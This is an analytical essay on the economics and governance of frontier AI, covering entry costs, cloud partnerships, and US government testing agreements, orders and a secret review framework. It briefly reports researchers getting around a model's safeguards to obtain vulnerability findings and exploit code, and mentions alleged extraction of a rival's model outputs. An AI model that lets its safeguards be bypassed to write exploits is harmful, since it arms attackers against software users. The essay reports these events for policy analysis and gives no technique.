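When the fixed cost quadruples and the market stays the same, three of the five firms have to leave. The remaining two charge double the margin over the cost of serving customers. If the market also quadruples, it can support five firms again. So the rising cost of training doesn't by itself mean fewer developers. If fixed costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the market has to grow equally fast to support the same number. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that, but some of that growth may have come at the expense of other developers, and the company expects its growth to slow.

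The model leaves out several important things. Products differ, so a developer with loyal customers in one field can survive where the model predicts it could not. Fierce price competition, by contrast, reduces the number of developers. If identical firms undercut one another until the price equals *c*, none of them recovers any of its fixed cost, and in the long run only one can stay. Investors can also keep unprofitable firms going for years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $21 billion. Google can fund its models from its search business. There may therefore be more developers today than could support themselves by selling AI.

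### Why a bigger market may not bring in more firms

In the model, firms take the fixed cost as given, like the price of a licence. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries in which firms choose how much to spend on making their products more attractive. His main cases were food and drink companies, which advertise heavily. In a bigger market, a firm gains more from winning customers with a better product or a better-known brand, so it is willing to spend more. Its rivals have to match the spending or lose customers. Fixed costs therefore rise with the market, and the growth doesn't create room for many more firms.

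The entry model can show this too. If firms always spend a fixed fraction *s* of the market's size, so that F = sM, the number of firms becomes

n = √(1/s) − 1

and the size of the market drops out. With *s* at one fortieth, five firms fit whether *M* is $400 billion or $40 trillion.

Frontier AI looks like the kind of industry Sutton describes. A developer that trains a better model can offer it to every customer at once, so a given improvement is worth more in a larger market. Spending on compute has risen steeply with demand, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". But the argument depends on customers moving to whichever model is best. Some prefer a cheap model, or one that specialises in their work, and extra spending on general ability may not win them over. Raising spending would also stop being profitable if larger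 training runs no longer produced noticeably better models.

Sutton's argument concerns how many firms a market has room for, not which ones. If the frontier had room for five companies, a different five could fill it every few years, and none would be entrenched. The current leaders would be entrenched only if they had advantages that a newcomer with the same amount of money could not buy.

### Korinek and Vipra on tipping

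The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have looked for such advantages in the market for foundation models. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their work for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes the market as very competitive in October 2024. Fourteen companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and prices were so low that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models.

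Korinek and Vipra argue that this could change quickly, because a model is expensive to train but fairly cheap to run, and one model can serve many industries, from copy-editing to medical diagnosis. The early leaders had also secured much of the available compute, data and talent. An earlier study by Korinek and Vipra, summarised in Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, gives an example of how late arrivals can lose out. By then, 79% of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, which collects text for training, so a newcomer could no longer gather for free what the first developers had taken.

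They worry that the market could "tip", meaning that one firm's lead brings it further advantages until its competitors give up, as happened with several online platforms in the early 2010s. They acknowledge that one cause of tipping is weaker here, because a chatbot, unlike a social network, mostly doesn't become more useful to each person as more people use it.

Two years later, three developers share the lead, and the market has not tipped to a single company. But fourteen companies overtaking GPT-4 is a weaker sign of competition than it seems, because GPT-4 was already a year and a half old by then, and it is much easier to reach the previous year's level than the current one.

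### Advantages that could reinforce themselves

User data is the most familiar example of a self-reinforcing advantage. A good model attracts users, their questions and corrections help the developer improve it, and the better model attracts more users. People also get used to one system and don't want to learn another. So far these advantages haven't protected any developer very well. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an enormous early lead in users, but Parekh describes Anthropic, which had only $41 million of revenue in 2023, as having taken the top position. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to several models that people disliked and to a strong new one from OpenAI. If user data gave a decisive advantage, a few unpopular models shouldn't have mattered so much.

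The shortage of chips may be a bigger obstacle to newcomers. When there isn't enough compute for everyone who can pay, suppliers tend to favour customers who sign large contracts years ahead. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. A new developer that raised $20 billion could find that others had already reserved most of the capacity it needed. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

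However, the leading developers do not yet control most of the world's compute. Epoch AI points out that a newcomer could still outbid someone for the large amount of AI compute outside the top laboratories. Epoch expects that those laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, and a newcomer would have to get its compute largely from them.

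The most serious possibility is that leaders use their AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The assumption that every firm faces the same fixed cost would then be false, because a developer whose private model chose better experiments could make the same progress with less compute than a newcomer. It could use the compute it saved to get further ahead. The extreme case would be an intelligence explosion, which Cotra fears could make one company far more capable than the rest. The prospectus is good evidence of Anthropic's plans but not of whether they will work, since a company selling shares has reasons both to promise great things and to list every risk.

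### Cloud companies that own part of their customers

Developers without data centres of their own have mostly rented compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have also bought shares in these developers. Much of the money a cloud company invests in a developer can return to it as rent for its chips, leaving it with a stake in the developer as well as the revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the cloud companies are in the best position to profit in the long run, because they gain when any developer needs more compute and can afford to lose money in the meantime.

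Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors at the same time. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could keep scarce compute for their own products and learn things about its business that would help them compete with it.

In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the contracts gave the cloud companies a share in the developers' revenue or equity, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights, and required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make compute and engineers harder for other developers to get, and could make it costly for a developer to change clouds. They did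 not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered the same partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided that none of them qualified for investigation under its merger rules. It concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. The authority did not decide whether the partnerships harmed competition.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one cloud company. It uses several kinds of chip, rents compute from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and has begun leasing capacity in data centres that its partners will run for it. The investors also have limited power inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carry no votes, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the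 votes on most shareholder matters. But even without votes, a supplier can hurt a customer that can't get enough chips elsewhere. Corrigan worries that companies which control computing infrastructure can in effect "pick winners and losers".

A developer can avoid this dependence if it is already very large. Several suppliers each wanted contracts with Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars, so Anthropic could make them compete for its business, but a small developer has no such bargaining power.

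### Would a crash help the leaders?

Companies are spending this much because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. If it doesn't, some will be unable to pay for the compute they have ordered. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those of the railroads, leaving the industry more concentrated than before.

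The end of the railroad boom shows how bad such a bust can be. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, writes that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 brought down more than a hundred railroads and started a five-year depression. When many firms fail together, their assets sell cheaply, and only buyers who still have money can buy them.

In autumn 2026 investors became more nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value on 29 October, its worst trading day ever, even though revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7% late that day. Chittum reports that both companies had missed analysts' forecasts while spending enormous amounts on AI. Microsoft did better than expected, and its shares rose.

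These falls don't clearly support Wheeler's prediction, since they hit companies he would expect to do the buying. Those companies also have less spare cash than they used to. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (the money left from operations after capital expenditure) over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. At Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. But the big spenders could recover much of that money by building less, and they have large businesses outside AI. An independent developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts would find it much harder to cut back.

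The leading developers were not short of money either. Anthropic (2026) sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November. A day earlier, it had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history. Investors were still willing to buy shares in a leading developer while lowering their valuations of some of its suppliers. This fits a milder version of Wheeler's argument, in which nervous investors keep funding the leaders and stop funding everyone else. A severe crash could hurt the leaders too, and a cloud company might then absorb Anthropic or OpenAI along with other rivals.

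An AI crash could also make it cheaper for new developers to enter the market. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Investors lost heavily, but the cable remained in place. Nandlall expects utilities and infrastructure funds to buy assets cheaply after an AI crash. New developers might benefit if these buyers rented the assets to anyone who could pay.

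AI chips don't last as long as cable, though. Google says that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt company's assets a few years after a crash would get good buildings and power connections, but chips well behind the latest ones. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also argues that AI lacks the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms. But it suggests that openly available models could outlive a crash and be useful to others, much as the fibre was.

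### Why cheaper computing mostly helps followers

Any particular level of AI capability soon becomes much cheaper to reach, which is the strongest reason to doubt that costs will keep newcomers out. If the computing power chips provide per dollar grows by 49% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $670 million next year and $450 million the year after. Researchers also find algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that these cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. Together with the cheaper chips, they would reduce the cost of the $1 billion run to about $50 million in two years.

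Followers also save on research, because the leaders have already paid to find out what works. Denain and Wu list several ways in which this knowledge spreads, including published papers, rumours and training on the output of a leading model. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A company that copies can skip many failed experiments, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 23%, against OpenAI's 10%, fits this idea. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to learn from them. Z.ai's share of 12% doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

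These savings help much less if a company wants to reach the frontier. In the two years it takes the cost of a $1 billion run to fall to $50 million, the cost of a frontier run would rise to about $12 billion if it kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The leaders can also use the cheaper chips and better algorithms. If one developer spends ten times as much as another, and both get four times as much out of each dollar, the first still has ten times as much effective compute. A company also can't overtake the leader by copying, because at the frontier there is nobody left to copy and it has to start paying for its own failed experiments.

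A small developer could still get ahead by discovering a much better algorithm and keeping it secret. It would have to find the algorithm with far fewer experiments than its rivals can run, then raise enough money to use it at full scale before they worked it out.

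## What the US government and the AI companies have agreed

Because so few companies train frontier models, the US government can deal with each separately. Critics often use the word "deals" for three different kinds of arrangement. A bilateral deal needs one company's consent. A shared framework offers the same terms to several companies, and each can decline. A unilateral order binds a company whether it agrees or not. The government has used all three since August 2024, sometimes within days of one another.

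### Testing agreements with five companies

The earliest agreements date from 29 August 2024, under President Biden. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, which later became CAISI. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

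Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute could not force either company to hand over a model. NIST's announcement doesn't mention any duty to follow the institute's suggestions or any set waiting period before a release.

At the time, AI companies were also legally required to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Biden had imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. President Trump scrapped it, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, but the voluntary agreements survived.

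On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the government had renegotiated its agreements with the first two companies to sign, to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions, but it did not say which terms had changed. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said only that the older partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

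According to NIST, developers often give CAISI's testers versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so they can see what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can warn a company that its model is dangerous, but NIST has not said that CAISI can delay the release.

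CAISI also has little money for this work. Axios reports that its operating budget is $15 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to do what the action plan asks. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it may now publish less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they carried out a new executive order.

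### An executive order, called off and then signed

Trump had planned to sign that order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony a day ahead, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the president that morning. One official said that Sacks had "derailed it". Sacks reportedly told Trump that some people in the industry feared a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow down American developers.

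Trump's explanation was that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's supporters had urged him to go further and make testing of advanced models mandatory.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The leaked draft had given the government 90 days to review a model before its release, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the signed version cut this to 30. The cut was a concession to companies that wanted to release models quickly, though nobody has shown that Sacks's call caused it. The promise not to create a licensing system was already in the draft.

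The White House's text of the order gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop the classified benchmark and threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. The developer can let officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any planned release to trusted partners.
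4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early.

The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It does not limit how long those partners can have exclusive access, so a developer could follow the process exactly and still keep its model from the public for much longer than a month. It also gives no criteria for choosing the partners beyond the general aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

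A developer can ignore the process, since the order sets no penalty, and section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing. But the order doesn't protect companies that take part, because under section 5(c) it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days or rejected a partner without giving a reason, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

Section 3(c) protects companies less than it seems to. It prevents officials from claiming that section 3 gives them a licensing power, but section 5(a) expressly preserves every power they already have. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing power to require export licences for an AI model.

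### The letter that took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies, invests in and competes with Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

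*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the administration about the problem. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic had to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, or face civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick cited laws on technology that foreign military intelligence could use, but he did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

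Unlike a published regulation, the letter was private and applied to one company. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official whom Schneider interviewed, called it an "is-informed" letter. He explained that export law can treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in California. Lutnick's letter therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

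Anthropic complied but disputed the need for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the vulnerabilities the company had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It later tested eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit.

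The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's tests are detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in their result. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger justified the order, because the letter did not include the government's evidence.

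Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations without a licence, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him calling the organisations "trusted partners", the executive order's term. Fable remained blocked until 30 June, when a second letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this came 18 days after the original order. Even then, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other organisations could use Mythos.

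In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June the company published its commitments. It would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers. It would quickly report serious ways of bypassing the safeguards, share intelligence about attackers before publishing it, and set aside staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research. It would also help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

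Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. The company gave no end date for the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. It had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

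### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model also faced restrictions, but they came as a request. On 24 June, twelve days after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology policy. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

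The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), said the company had told the government who the partners were. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company had sent the White House a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they couldn't give details of how officials were approving the names.

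OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days later. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying that the company did not need any. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, but said that it preferred not to stagger its releases. Altman later called the process "very productive".

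None of these accounts mentions a legal order requiring OpenAI to comply with the request. But the government had just shown that it could take a rival's best models off the market in an evening, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same treatment. McGuire had already concluded from Anthropic's case that the voluntary system was "kind of mandatory".

On 21 July, Google said that it had also given government officials access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

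### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies also attended, but a source in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

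The White House had no plans to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but, as Axios points out, not the framework. An official responded that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

Reports differ on how much the leading companies had seen before the meeting. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. On the day of the meeting, Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that these three companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. Both reports could be true if the companies had commented on an early draft and not yet seen the finished text, but neither outlet reported this.

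A company that comments on a draft can influence the rules it will work under. The executive order told the agencies to design the framework with AI developers. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. This shows that at least one developer was involved early, but not that Anthropic wrote any particular term.

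It's also unclear whether anyone has formally joined. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Forlini could not establish whether the text was final. Companies may have accepted the terms in conversation without signing anything.

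Nolan gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly applies to models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If this account is right, the framework uses a different test from the executive order, which refers only to cyber capabilities and doesn't mention whether a model is open or closed.

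Companies should reportedly submit models that are almost ready for release. Officials from several parts of the government would review each model for up to 30 days. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs who uses it and limits access for the developer's own employees. Those limits could restrain a company that wanted to use a powerful model internally before releasing it. But a company that never planned to release a model would apparently have no reason to submit it.

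Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left their developers out of the preview. A coalition sent a letter asking for the framework to be published, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still secret on 10 September. Conner confirmed that it was still secret on 13 October, and no later publication is known.

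### Deals, frameworks and orders

| Arrangement | Kind | Could the company refuse? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Bilateral deals | Yes | None in the 2024 memoranda, and none announced since |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unilateral instruction to federal agencies | It asks nothing compulsory of companies | Binds the agencies, but gives companies no rights they can enforce |
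| Commerce Department letter of 12 June | Unilateral order to Anthropic | No | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | One company's promises to the government | In law, yes | No penalties announced |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Request to OpenAI | In law, yes | None known |
| Framework of August 2026 | Shared framework | Yes, according to the order | None under the order |

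The CAISI agreements best fit the definition of a bilateral deal. Military purchases are also bilateral, but in those the government is buying a product. Six companies signed a pledge on audits and internal controls at the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), which is a shared arrangement rather than a bilateral one.

The interventions over Fable and GPT-5.6 are harder to classify. Anthropic's commitments look like a bilateral deal, but the company announced them on the day the government lifted an order that had kept its best models off the market. OpenAI could legally refuse the White House's request, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic. In both cases the government was negotiating with a single company that it had the power to harm seriously. This fits better with the worry that a few officials could decide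 who gets to use the most capable AI than with the idea that leading developers arrange favours for themselves, at least in June, when two of them lost sales.

Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing, while officials insist that OpenAI never needed approval. For 18 days, export law did require Anthropic to have a licence to serve any foreign user. The framework does not require one, so "voluntary" accurately describes the executive order. But "de facto licensing" better describes what a leading American developer has faced since June, because it knows that the Commerce Department can stop a release with a private letter. It is uncertain how strong that pressure is. The clearest test would be a developer that refused a review and released its model anyway, and no such case is publicly known.

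## How a private agreement can become a barrier for competitors

An agreement between officials and one company doesn't bind anyone else. It can still hold back that company's competitors if it raises their costs, leaves them unsure about the rules or makes customers trust them less.

In a letter to President Trump on 9 September 2026, 28 organisations warned that the government's unpublished framework could disadvantage competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories included the conservative-leaning R Street Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress. They wrote that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies may "unduly influence market structure". They also wanted Congress to see the framework, since its members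 are working on AI laws.

The letter doesn't explain how the harm would come about, and it names no developer that has lost money or customers. Its signatories are advocacy groups and think tanks, not AI developers. They could still be right, for at least five reasons. Companies with an agreement may know rules that outsiders have to guess. Officials may build their tests around those companies' methods. Compliance may cost a small company as much as a large one. Buyers may treat a government review as an endorsement. Organisations with early access to a model may get a head start.

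### Two theories of how rules protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually want regulation because the state can keep new competitors out. The few firms that benefit from such a rule each gain enough to lobby hard for it, while the loss is spread so thinly across millions of customers that they hardly notice. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

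Later researchers widened the idea of capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A law that companies have weakened can therefore count as capture even if it doesn't keep competitors out. Influence alone doesn't count, because officials often need technical advice that only the companies can give. Frontier AI has three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make capture more likely: innovation is fast, regulators know less than the industry, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

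Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), explained how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs even when its own costs rise too. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its rivals loses money at once and can only hope to win it back later. If it raises their costs instead, it can gain immediately, because they have to charge more or sell less. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to a dominant firm.

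Suppose that a leader has *q* customers, and that a new rule raises the price it can charge by Δ*P* and its own cost per customer by Δ*C*. If it keeps the same customers, its profit changes by

(ΔP − ΔC) × q

Suppose the rule costs every company $20 million a year. A leader with 100 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while a rival with one million pays $20. If the rival raises its price and the leader can then charge $1 more, the leader gains 80 cents per customer after covering its own 20 cents, or $80 million a year.

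But the leader can raise its price only if that rival had been keeping it down. If several large developers compete for the same customers and each has the same 20-cent cost, none can easily raise its price by a dollar, and each might lose $20 million. So the same rule could raise a near-monopolist's profits without helping three evenly matched leaders.

Honest officials could accidentally write a rule that protects incumbents, so proof that nobody lobbied for the framework would not show that it is harmless.

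### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, months before the US government signed its first testing agreements. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with experts at European Union or British organisations. They did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI.

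When asked which kinds of industry influence mattered most, experts in 15 of 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The social or technical status of industry figures and influence over the media came up in 7 each. These counts don't measure how much influence the companies had.

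Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of strict rules that kept competitors out. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One said developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory "moats" because they had not managed to commercialise their products. The other, an economist, thought regulation could add little to the obstacles in an industry where a single training run costs a billion dollars.

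The first of these reasons no longer holds, now that Anthropic alone takes in more than $11 billion a quarter. The economist's reason has become stronger, because training costs have kept rising. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, maps how the industry influences policy. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. News coverage can show companies trying to influence officials, but it is weak evidence of whether any competitor was harmed.

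### Rules that outsiders have to guess

A secret rule can hold back an outside company only if the company has to follow it and would build or schedule its model differently if it knew the rule. Officials must also be unwilling to explain the rule to anyone who asks.

Some companies know more than others about the terms of government reviews. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, this could matter because companies that know the terms of a review can build for them, while the others have to guess. If the review takes place in a high-security environment, as Nolan's sources described, a developer that knows this can prepare while its model is still training,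 but one that finds out afterwards may have to wait.

Nobody has shown that an outsider has lost time in this way. The order, as published in the Federal Register, says officials may share their assessments of cyber capabilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and any developer can ask whether its model is covered. These provisions would remove much of the disadvantage if officials answered a small company as quickly and fully as they answer OpenAI, but there is no public record of how they handle such requests.

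The companies inside the agreement also have to guess what some of its terms mean. Ramkumar (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that developers and the White House could disagree about which models count as "state-of-the-art".

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a published framework would tell sophisticated adversaries what officials do and don't check, as The Next Web points out. But officials could publish who has to submit a model and how long the review takes without publishing the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

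Companies can also acquire inside knowledge by hiring officials. Fortune (2026) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. She left the government soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, more than a year before the executive order. An official who joined a developer after working on the current framework would have far more useful knowledge than Kelly did. Fortune also suggests that hiring former Biden officials may have soured Anthropic's relations with Trump's technology team.

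### Tests built around the insiders' methods

A test unfairly favors insiders if an equally safe model fails it, or costs more to get through it, because the developer used a different safety method. For example, a company that keeps its weights private can run a filter that reads every request and blocks dangerous ones. Another company might remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. If officials tested only the quality of the filter, the second company would fail.

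A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. Their competitors would then have to spend money to meet the requirement, while the large companies would not. Salop and Scheffman described this kind of strategy as raising rivals' costs.

AI companies have had opportunities to pursue such agreements. In July 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating release standards with developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework to assess how severe a flaw in a model is. The two had just disagreed about severity, and Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities Fable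 found as minor, so it had an interest in a lenient scale.

A company's interest in how the tests are designed doesn't show that it influenced them, and outsiders can't check by comparing the finished tests with any company's methods. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public has "no visibility" into who is shaping the framework and can't judge the quality of its benchmarks.

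The exemption for open-weight models suggests that the leading developers did not get everything they wanted. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had designed the framework to protect themselves, they would hardly have exempted their cheapest competitors. Nvidia, which makes open-weight models, was also at the August meeting. Companies with such different interests may agree on very little, and officials could not have pleased all of them with one set of tests.

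### The cost of compliance

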